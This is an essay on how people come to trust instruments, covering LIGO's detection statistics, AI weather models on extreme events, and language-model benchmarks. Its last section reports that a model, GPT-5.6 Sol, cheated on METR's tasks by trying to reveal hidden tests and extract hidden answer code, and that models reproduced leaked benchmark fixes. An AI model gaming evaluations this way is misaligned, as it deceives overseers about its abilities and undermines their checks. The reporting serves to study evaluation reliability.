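On 14 September 2015, at 09:50:45 UTC, both detectors recorded a signal that lasted about a fifth of a second. Its frequency rose from 35 to 250 hertz, and its strain peaked at 1.0 × 10⁻²¹. It arrived at Livingston first and at Hanford 6.9 milliseconds later. Light takes 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, so a longer delay would have ruled out a single gravitational wave. The Hanford signal was inverted compared with the Livingston one, as expected from the detectors' orientations.

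The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of a signal with that of typical noise, was 24 for the two detectors together. But LIGO's noise includes sudden bursts that do not follow a simple statistical law, so the ratio alone does not give the chance of a false alarm. Abbott and colleagues estimated that chance with a more elaborate version of Weber's delays. They shifted one detector's record by much more than 10 milliseconds, so that no wave could appear in both records at the same time, and counted the coincidences that remained. They repeated this about 10 million times with 16 days of data, which gave them the equivalent of 608,000 years of chance coincidences.

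None of these was as strong as the real event. The search sorted candidates into three classes, and noise could produce a strong event in any of them, so the group divided 608,000 years by three and reported a false-alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years. The chance that noise would produce such an event in 16 days is therefore less than about 2 in 10 million.

*Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a second analysis gave a far smaller probability, about 1.4 in 100 billion. *GW150914* (2016) explains that this figure assumes noise is equally likely to resemble any of the predicted signals within a group. The collaboration could not be sure of that, so it quoted the weaker limit. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) reports that better calibration later lowered the event's score from 23.6 to 22.7, still higher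 than the score of any chance coincidence.

Shifting the records works only if noise at one site is independent of noise at the other. If a magnetic storm disturbed both detectors at once, the disturbances would no longer line up in the shifted data, and the estimated false-alarm rate would be too low. The group therefore exposed the detectors to magnetic fields, radio waves, sound and vibration, and measured how strongly they responded. Sensors at each site recorded these disturbances during the event, and the group calculated from the readings that they could account for at most 6 percent of the signal's size.

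### With and without Einstein's waveforms

General relativity predicts that two black holes orbiting each other lose energy to gravitational waves, move closer together and orbit faster, so the waves grow stronger and rise in frequency until the black holes merge. The main search compared the data with about 250,000 waveforms calculated from the theory for different masses and spins. It slid each waveform along the data to find times when the two matched closely. This method, called matched filtering, can find a signal too weak to see by eye.

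Searching for 250,000 expected shapes raises the chance of finding one of them in noise. The shifted data account for most of this risk, because the search had just as many chances to find those shapes there. LIGO's first detection also came from a search that used no waveforms from general relativity. That search looked for extra energy that appeared consistently in both detectors, and it reported the event within three minutes. *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* reports that two more searches of this kind confirmed the signal within hours, before the searches with templates had found it.

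The search without templates gave a false-alarm rate of less than one in 22,500 years. This figure still relied on one expectation from theory, because Abbott and colleagues had put signals with rising frequency in a separate class, where noise bursts are rarer. When they dropped this separation, four chance coincidences scored at least as high as the event, and the false-alarm rate rose to one in 8,400 years. The detection therefore did not depend on waveforms predicted from Einstein's theory, although they strengthened the evidence.

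Abbott and colleagues also reconstructed the signal twice, once from black-hole waveforms and once from a combination of simple wavelets, without assuming anything about the signal's source. The two reconstructions overlapped by 94 percent.

Identifying the source required much more theory. In general relativity, the frequency f of the waves and the rate ḟ at which it rises give the "chirp mass", a combination of the two orbiting masses:

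M = (c³/G) × [(5/96) π^(−8/3) f^(−11/3) ḟ]^(3/5)

Here G is the gravitational constant. The chirp mass calculated from the signal was about 30 times the Sun's mass, which corresponds to a frequency rising by about 560 hertz per second as it passes 60 hertz. The two objects together must therefore have had a mass of at least about 70 Suns. To orbit 75 times a second, they had to be only about 350 kilometres apart, and black holes are the only known objects of that mass small enough to orbit so closely.

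The signal also provided a test that general relativity could have failed. The early part of the signal gave the masses of the original black holes, from which the theory predicted the mass and spin of the final one. The end of the signal gave a separate estimate of that mass and spin, which agreed with the prediction. As with Jupiter's moons, the pattern in the output was itself evidence against a fault in the instrument.

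### Gamma rays and light

The two LIGO detectors have nearly the same design, so agreement between them is good evidence against a local disturbance but weaker evidence against a fault in the design. Other kinds of telescope usually can't check a detection of colliding black holes, because these collisions usually give off no light. They can check a detection of colliding neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars, because those collisions do produce light.

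On 17 August 2017, LIGO and Virgo detected gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. About 1.7 seconds after the merger, NASA's Fermi satellite recorded a short burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. Fermi sees roughly 40 short bursts a year, so the chance of an unrelated burst starting within two seconds after the merger is about 2.5 in a million, even without considering direction. About 11 hours later, astronomers found a new point of light in a galaxy some 130 million light-years away, inside the area of sky that LIGO and Virgo had indicated.

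A gamma-ray detector counts energetic photons and, unlike LIGO, has no long arms or hanging mirrors. An optical telescope shares no important part with either of them. Hacking valued this kind of agreement between unlike instruments. Fermi sent out its notice automatically, within seconds, before LIGO had announced anything, so van Fraassen's suggestion that people had tuned their instruments to agree does not fit this case.

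One such event did not satisfy everyone. On her blog Backreaction (2019), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder was still asking for independent confirmation two years later, and complained that only members of the collaboration know what happens before an announcement. In the observing run that began in April 2019, LIGO and Virgo had issued 41 alerts and retracted 8 of them. Ten of the rest seemed to involve a neutron star, but no telescope had seen a matching signal.

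The retractions show that the first alerts are not reliable on their own, which is why the collaboration checks them. Failing to see light from a merger is weaker evidence against LIGO, because the merger may be too far away, or its position so uncertain that telescopes search the wrong place. Hossenfelder was right, though, that other kinds of instruments had rarely confirmed LIGO's detections, so trust in most of them depends on the detectors' calibration and their agreement with each other.

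### A real wave checks the laser

LIGO's history fits Collins's regress badly in one respect. Between 2002 and 2011, an earlier generation of detectors made joint observations and found no gravitational waves. Physicists did not conclude that the detectors were bad, because they had judged them by something other than whether they found waves. They used the calibration to calculate how strong a wave had to be for the detectors to register it, and reported that stronger waves were rarer than a certain limit.

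They also had a reason to believe the waves existed that Weber lacked in 1969. In the 1970s Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a neutron star that sends out regular radio pulses, in orbit around another star. Taylor and Joel Weisberg later used the timing of the pulses to show that the pair was losing energy, as expected if it was emitting gravitational waves. Radio telescopes had supplied part of the "correct result" without any gravitational-wave detector, although these observations did not show how often LIGO should detect a merger.

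Collins's objection about surrogates still applies to LIGO's calibration, because the calibration laser pushes on one mirror, while a gravitational wave changes the distances between all of them. General relativity implies that the two have nearly the same effect on the output if the wavelength is much longer than the arms. At 250 hertz the wavelength is 1,200 kilometres, or 300 times the length of an arm. But a critic who doubts general relativity could also doubt this argument.

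A direct comparison became possible only when the detectors were sensitive enough to record very strong signals. *GW240925 and GW250207* (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2026) reports two gravitational waves from merging black holes that arrived when the Hanford detector was not in its normal state. On 25 September 2024, a mistaken setting had made Hanford's readings wrong by up to about 20 percent in amplitude and 12 degrees in phase, and the error varied with frequency. The Livingston and Virgo detectors were working normally.

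The group first ignored the on-site measurements of Hanford's error, which had been made by pushing on a mirror with a laser. They assumed that the gravitational wave had a shape allowed by general relativity, and worked out what error would reconcile Hanford's data with that shape and with the data from the other two detectors. The result agreed with the on-site measurements but was less precise. Through the comparison, the group also found and corrected a long-standing inconsistency in how the analysis handled calibration errors.

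The second wave arrived on 7 February 2025 with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 69, nearly three times that of the first detection. Hanford had only just started up, and its mirrors were still changing shape slightly as they warmed. The calibration laser could not yet give reliable measurements, so the group had to calibrate the detector with the wave itself. Unlike in September, nobody could check that calibration on site.

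Using a wave to calibrate a detector makes it harder to use the same data to test general relativity. If the Hanford data do not fit the predicted shape, either the detector or the theory may be wrong. Abac and colleagues warn that a calibration error can imitate or hide a departure from the theory. On-site measurements could distinguish a detector error from a departure in September 2024, but in February 2025 only agreement with Livingston and Virgo could help.

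Those detectors cannot reveal every shared error either. A gravitational wave's strength is inversely proportional to the distance it has travelled. If all three detectors responded 10 percent too weakly at every frequency, their data would still agree with each other and with the predicted shape, but physicists would place the source about 11 percent too far away.

The neutron-star merger of 2017 provides a rough check on this, because astronomers can measure the distance to its galaxy without gravitational waves. Physicists estimated from the waves alone that the source was between about 85 and 157 million light-years away. The range is wide mainly because the tilt of the stars' orbit is unknown. The galaxy is about 130 million light-years away, which is within that range. This agreement makes it unlikely that all the detectors respond half as strongly as physicists think, but the check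 is too rough to reveal an error of 10 percent.

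## Neural-network weather models

LIGO's physicists could calculate how their detector should respond to a gravitational wave long before they recorded one, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a neural network that forecasts the weather. Such a network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable constants, called weights, which software sets by fitting the function to examples. Its makers can read every weight but cannot say what most of them contribute to a forecast. However, people can check a forecast within days and compare it with forecasts from models that compute the weather from the laws of physics.

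### Two ways to compute the weather

A physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at each point. It uses equations for the motion and heating of air to calculate how those values change. For example, air accelerates from high pressure towards low pressure. Leaving aside friction and the Earth's rotation, the acceleration is (1/ρ) × (Δp/Δx), where ρ is the density of the air and Δp is the difference in pressure over a distance Δx. A difference of 100 pascals over 100 kilometres adds about half a metre per second to the wind in ten minutes. The model updates every point a few minutes at a time until it reaches the time of the forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than the grid spacing.

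A neural network for weather has no such equations. It learns from past records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

1. Software gives the network the state of the atmosphere at some past moment.
2. The network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds them up and passes the sums through simple curves, layer after layer, to produce a guess at the state six hours later.
3. The software compares the guess with the record and calculates the average squared error.
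4. It works out how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.
5. It repeats these steps with examples from nearly 40 years.

To forecast ten days ahead, the trained network starts from the current state of the atmosphere and runs 40 times, taking each output as its next input. Such a model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physical models, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

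Neural-network weather models are less independent of physical models than they seem. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. Most also start each forecast from an estimate of the atmosphere's state that a physical model helped produce.

ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which also runs the leading physical model. Since February 2025 ECMWF has run a learned model, AIFS, alongside it. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, gives a single forecast, while its successor GenCast gives an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. A newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, specialises in tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, on storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts were on average as good as leading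 operational models' forecasts made at least a day later.

### What a 30 percent chance of rain means

If 15 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble bring rain to a town tomorrow, the forecast chance of rain is 30 percent. A dry day would not show that this was wrong. To check it, someone has to collect all the days with a 30 percent forecast and count how many were wet. Probability calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 60 of 200 days with a 30 percent forecast should be wet, though chance alone could easily make it 50 or 70.

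A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A forecaster who says 80 percent on two days out of seven and 10 percent on the other five is also perfectly calibrated if it rains at those rates, and these forecasts do help people decide.

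The Brier score distinguishes them. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of rain and o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster gets 0.21 and the second 0.11. For a quantity such as temperature, meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, applied these scores to 2022 temperature forecasts over land. They compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two operational learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, which is a version of GenCast. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25 percent lower than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 17 percent lower. The physical ensemble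 was also overconfident, because its members lay too close together. A standard statistical correction, based on its errors in earlier years, lowered its CRPS by 14 percent, which is more than half the difference between it and WeatherNext 2.

Rare events contribute very little to these averages, so a model that forecasts ordinary days very well could score highly and still fail in the worst storm of the decade.

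### A model that never saw a strong cyclone

Sun and colleagues tested this by controlling a network's training data. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed from one copy of the training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which took out roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and 25 percent of the data. They also made a second copy with the same amount removed at random but the strong cyclones kept, to control for the smaller amount of data.

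Five networks were trained on each version of the data and tested on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, with pressures below 970 hPa. The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Those trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. If the forecast began when a cyclone was already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

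For Hurricane Lee in 2023, these networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output suggested an error. They were about as accurate as the other networks on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual test scores would not have revealed the problem.

These networks had trained on many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but this did not help them with tropical cyclones. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive the storms of higher latitudes, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two.

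Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped networks forecast them in another. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. The resulting networks still forecast that cyclones in that region would intensify, many of them to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were as good as those from a network trained on the full data.

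*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) later looked for the same effect in an actual disaster. In April 2024, Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third learned model, FuXi, got the timing right but stayed below 33. The training data contained similar storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers think GraphCast and AIFS learned from those. They found no evidence that these two models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. They did not retrain either of these two models without the similar storms, which would have been very expensive, so the evidence is less direct than for cyclones.

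The range of events a learned model can forecast reliably therefore depends on which events are physically similar. To judge whether GraphCast would fail in Dubai, meteorologists needed to know what kind of storm was coming and whether the training data included strong examples of it. The highest rainfall ever recorded in Dubai was a poor guide to whether the model would fail there.

### Record heat, cold and wind

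Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each place and calendar month in the data for 1979 to 2017. They then picked out every case in 2020 that broke one of these records. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and another learned model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast.

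Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking temperatures, HRES was better than all three learned models at nearly all lead times. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. Physical models have no such cap, because their equations apply at temperatures nobody has yet recorded.

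Critics offer another explanation, that a network trained to reduce squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm has an equal chance of bringing 0 or 40 millimetres of rain, the best forecast by squared error is 20, although 20 will not fall. HRES computes one physically possible future, so it can forecast 40.

A simple model shows how this could produce the pattern in the records. Suppose temperatures at some place have a standard deviation of 4 degrees around their average. A physical forecast equals the true temperature plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. To get the smallest squared error, a statistician should multiply the forecast's distance from the average by

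4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8.

Multiplying the forecast's departure from average by 0.8 reduces its typical error from 2 degrees to about 1.8. But on a record-hot day, 12 degrees above average, the adjusted forecast is on average 2.4 degrees too cool and has a typical error of 2.9 degrees, compared with 2 for the original. This bias grows in proportion to how far the day is above average. Both forecasts contain the same information, since anyone can recover the original by dividing the adjusted departure by 0.8.

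*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore uses a score that measures how good the forecasts could be after the best statistical adjustment. GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. The adjustment uses the actual outcomes, so the score measures how much information the forecasts contained, which may be more than a forecaster could have used at the time.

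Smoothing does not easily explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results. In one test they raised and lowered all the forecasts by various amounts, then counted how many records each model correctly forecast and how many false alarms it gave. HRES did better than GraphCast throughout, whereas the two forecasts in the simple model would do about equally well.

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because an ensemble forecast doesn't have to be a single average. Wessel and colleagues made this comparison for heat in 2022. The table compares the forecasts for heat records. The first two columns cover forecasts three days ahead, and the last gives the range across forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

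| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Observed records divided by the number forecast | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physical, after correction | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Records occurred 48 percent more often than the physical ensemble's probabilities implied. The corrected probabilities were too high, while those from the learned ensembles were close to the observed frequency.

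These results depend on the reference data used to judge the forecasts. ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which the table uses, contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Judged against ERA5, the physical ensemble had a better Brier score for records than the learned ensembles at some lead times, including three days. Wessel and colleagues then judged the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles again did better, by 7 to 19 percent for records. As with the boiling point of water, people had to improve their reference values before they could judge the instruments.

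This is good evidence that physical models no longer forecast record heat better than learned ones, though it covers one variable in one year. It does not conflict with the cyclone experiment. Smoothing cannot explain the cyclone result, because Sun and colleagues compared networks trained in the same way on different data. Also, most heat records are local. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 would have been unremarkable in southern Spain, so a network could have learned about such heat from other places.

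Learned ensembles with strong cyclones in their training data also do well on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. The two operational ones beat the physical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe.

### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

All these tests compare forecasts with weather that happened. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, instead gave Pangu-Weather a steady atmosphere made from long-term averages, which resembles no single day in its training data. They then added a disturbance in one place and watched how the simulated weather responded.

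The researchers expected the model to fail because nothing in its training prevents it from linking distant places immediately. They thought a local change might affect the whole globe at once, whereas in the real atmosphere a disturbance cannot travel much faster than sound, which covers about 1,200 kilometres in an hour.

That did not happen in any of their four experiments. Steady heating in the tropics produced the winds that theorists had derived for it, as well as waves that spread into higher latitudes. A disturbance over the North Pacific grew into a storm and a series of further weather systems. When they started the model with pressures and winds out of balance, the air first flowed outwards and then began to circulate, as it should. In the fourth experiment, whether an Atlantic hurricane developed depended on the strength of the initial vortex and the amount of water vapour.

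Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model had encoded realistic physics for these experiments. The agreement was qualitative, and none of the disturbances was extreme, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would forecast a Category 5 cyclone. But the agreement makes it unlikely that the model only matches the current weather to similar days in the past. They needed a theory of the atmosphere to interpret the responses, but not a theory of the network.

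Sun and colleagues checked one physical relation in strong cyclones and found that FourCastNet violated it. Well above the ground, the wind speed V at a distance r from the centre should satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure and f depends on latitude. At 50 kilometres from the centre and 20 degrees from the equator, a wind of 50 metres per second requires that surface to rise by about 5 metres for every kilometre outwards. The cyclones in ERA5 obeyed the equation. FourCastNet's did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when strong cyclones were in the training data. Since those networks still forecast strong storms fairly well, breaking this rule cannot by itself explain why the others failed. A forecast can get a storm's strength roughly right with winds that do not fit its pressure.

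People can also use a weather model to create storms that nobody has seen. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in such a model and produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Such storms could help emergency planners, but nobody can check them against an outcome, so confidence in them has to come from tests like those on Pangu-Weather.

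### Why a learned model is unlike a thermometer

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that none of the usual reasons for trusting an instrument applies to a learned model. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022), he distinguishes instruments by what produces their output.

In a thermometer or a Geiger counter, a physical process connects the output to the thing measured. People can trust the instrument without understanding that process, as early astronomers trusted their telescopes, because the process works the same way every time. Once they find the conditions in which the instrument reads consistently, they can rely on it within those limits.

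A computer simulation, such as a physical weather model, produces its output by a procedure that people designed. No causal process ensures that the output is right, so people have to know which principles the procedure uses and when those principles hold. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but people can examine the equations and the methods for solving them.

Duede thinks a learned model meets neither condition. A computer runs it, but the function that the network has learned determines the output, rather than a causal link to the weather. Nobody knows which principles, if any, that function expresses. Accuracy on test data does not make up for this, because many networks can pass the same test and still behave differently in use, and the test may not include the rare events on which they differ. He concludes that trust in learned models needs a new kind of justification,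 not that scientists should distrust them.

Versions of FourCastNet trained with and without strong cyclones had similar scores on ordinary weather, but only those trained with them could forecast Category 5 cyclones. This suggests that a good score on ordinary weather is not a reason to trust a network's forecast of such a storm. Galileo's critics made a similar distinction when they accepted the telescope for towers but not for stars.

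The evidence gives less support to his contrast with physical instruments. Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed at the fixed points but not at high temperatures, so a steady causal process did not make extrapolation safe. A trained network is also steady, in that it applies the same function every time.

A thermometer responds mainly to one quantity, so a few dozen comparisons can cover its range. But Pangu-Weather's input consists of about 70 million numbers, and no set of tests can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. To apply test results to untested combinations, users need some idea of which combinations are alike, and in the cyclone experiment they got it from meteorology.

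Knowing a simulation's principles is also a weaker guarantee of its accuracy than one might infer from Duede's account. ECMWF's ensemble is based on well-established physics, yet it badly underestimated how often heat records would occur. Forecasters discovered this by comparing its forecast probabilities with the observed weather, as they would for a learned model. A physical model still has an advantage in unfamiliar conditions because its equations hold for cyclones of any strength, although its approximate formulas for clouds may not.

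### Trust without looking inside

Reliabilist philosophers think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computers and called it computational reliabilism. They argue that a person can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if the system is reliable, and that the person can show it is reliable without following its steps.

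*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the four sources of evidence that Durán and Formanek proposed. Each has a counterpart in weather forecasting.

- **Verification and validation**, such as comparing forecasts with weather stations.
- **Robustness analysis**, such as removing some of the training data or disturbing the starting state.
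- **A history of successful and unsuccessful use**, which grows with every day's forecast.
- **Expert knowledge**, such as knowing that tropical cyclones and winter storms work differently.

This answers part of Duede's argument. He shows that test accuracy alone is not enough, but reliabilists also use expert knowledge and robustness analysis. Sun and colleagues found a serious limit of FourCastNet without interpreting any of its weights. However, expert knowledge and much of the robustness analysis depend on a theory of the weather, so the approach can do without a theory of the instrument only if that theory of the weather is good.

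Paul Humphreys, who introduced the standard definition of opacity for computer simulations, objected that counting successes is not enough. A single error can be so serious that people should stop regarding a system as reliable, even if the error hardly changes the success rate. For example, a face-recognition system with an excellent record might identify an innocent person as a criminal.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physical models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. When a forecast misses such a turn, a coastal town may be poorly prepared for the storm or not prepared at all.

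A model's track record on extreme events accumulates slowly. The 20 Category 5 cyclones in Sun and colleagues' test occurred over six years. Even if a model had forecast all 20 correctly, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate would be about 14 percent. The 162,751 heat records are not all independent checks, because one heatwave breaks records at thousands of neighbouring points and on several days.

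Durán (2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*) accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem and gives different answers to it for different errors.

1. **The error may be random.** If running the algorithm again under similar conditions does not reproduce it, users had bad luck and need not change their view of the algorithm.
2. **Conditions may have changed.** A face-recognition system that worked well before the pandemic may fail when people wear masks. Users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone fixes the system.
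3. **The evidence of reliability may have been the wrong kind.** If better evidence becomes available and undermines the old, users must revise their judgement.
4. **Nobody may have thought of the relevant check.** Durán's example is a system that wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here he relies on experts to examine important outputs and debate the system's merits.

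Running a network again on the same input reveals little if it always gives the same output, because it will repeat any error. Retraining it is a more informative test. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on data without strong cyclones, starting each from different random weights. None of them correctly forecast how deep the Category 5 storms would become, which shows that the error was systematic.

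The second answer works when users can see that conditions have changed, as they can with a mask. But a forecast of a Category 5 cyclone may start while the storm is still weak and looks like many in the training data. The unfamiliar conditions arise later, during the forecast, and a network that cannot represent them will not show them. Users would need to know how strong the storm will become to tell that they should not trust the forecast of its strength.

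So the third and fourth answers matter most for cyclones. Meteorologists who had relied on average scores can require retraining experiments and separate scores for rare storms. They can still judge a system from outside, as reliabilists hold, but they can justify only a narrower claim, such as that a model is reliable for cyclones in oceans where its training data included strong ones, or in regions where storms work the same way.

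Durán adds that Humphreys may be asking for more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide, since every algorithm makes some mistakes. Schmidt and Blatt think the required reliability should depend on what is at stake. Suppose evacuating a city costs 2 percent of what an unexpected disaster would cost. Evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 2 percent. If a model underestimated the chance of disaster as much as the physical ensemble underestimated the chance of heat records, the real chance would be about 2.2 percent when the model gave 1.5 percent, and the city would wrongly decide not to evacuate.

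Reliability also depends on the person using the system. A meteorologist who knows about the missing cyclones would doubt a forecast that a storm will weaken, while an official who sees only the forecast might cancel the warning.

Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run physical and learned models side by side. A physical model would not share an error caused by a gap in the learned model's training data, so forecasters could notice the error from a disagreement about a storm's strength, even when they could not detect it from the learned model's output alone. Agreement would be weaker evidence that a forecast is right, because both models may start from the same wrong estimate of current weather.

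## Test scores and agreement among language models

Forecasters find out within days whether a learned weather model was right. Some questions that people ask language models, such as which compound is worth developing as a drug, may take years to check. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its makers first fit it to a vast collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

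The usual evidence for trusting a language model is its score on a benchmark, a set of tasks with known answers, which serves as a calibration. If a model gets 90 percent right, users can expect it to do about as well on other questions drawn in the same way. But benchmark writers can include only questions that somebody knows how to mark, so questions nobody can check come from a different population. The grating equation justifies using a spectrometer calibrated on hydrogen to measure other substances, but nobody has a comparable equation for language models.

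A score can also mislead about the tasks in the benchmark itself, as three cases from 2026 show.

### Faulty answer keys

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in software. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public projects. The model is given the bug report and the unfixed code, and writes its own fix. Automatic tests hidden from the model then check whether the fix works.

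OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which is not mentioned in the problem description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

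The auditors picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to all 500. But even if the other problems are sound, the 82 bad ones make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was already 80.9 percent.

Another flaw raised the scores. The original repairs are public, and some had ended up in the models' training data. With prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced details of the repairs, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A model trained on the repairs is not independent of the answer key. Similarly, a thermometer maker who copied a reference thermometer's readings and reported them as his own would get perfect agreement without learning anything about the thermometer he made.

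OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also flawed.

Agreement among models can sometimes expose errors in an answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven multiple-choice questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Thermometers had similarly revealed that the boiling point used to calibrate them was not fixed.

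### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. A language model needs a program, called a harness, to show it the state of the game and pass on its moves. The harness also determines what the model keeps from earlier turns.

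ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

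Those two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons before it moves. The scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent at the maximum setting, and 35.2 and 96.7 percent with reasoning switched off. What the model could carry over from earlier turns evidently affected the scores more than how long it reasoned.

Regnault rejected mercury thermometers for a similar fault, since their readings depended on the glass. If an ARC-AGI-3 score is supposed to be a property of the model alone, the harness should not affect it. ARC Prize replies that it uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

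That is reasonable as long as people distinguish the two, but many did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that reports, including its own, widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol.

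### A model that cheats

METR, a non-profit research group, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's 50 percent time horizon. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a method that the task forbids as cheating. For example, the model submitted unfinished work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

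The time horizon depends on what the evaluators do with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

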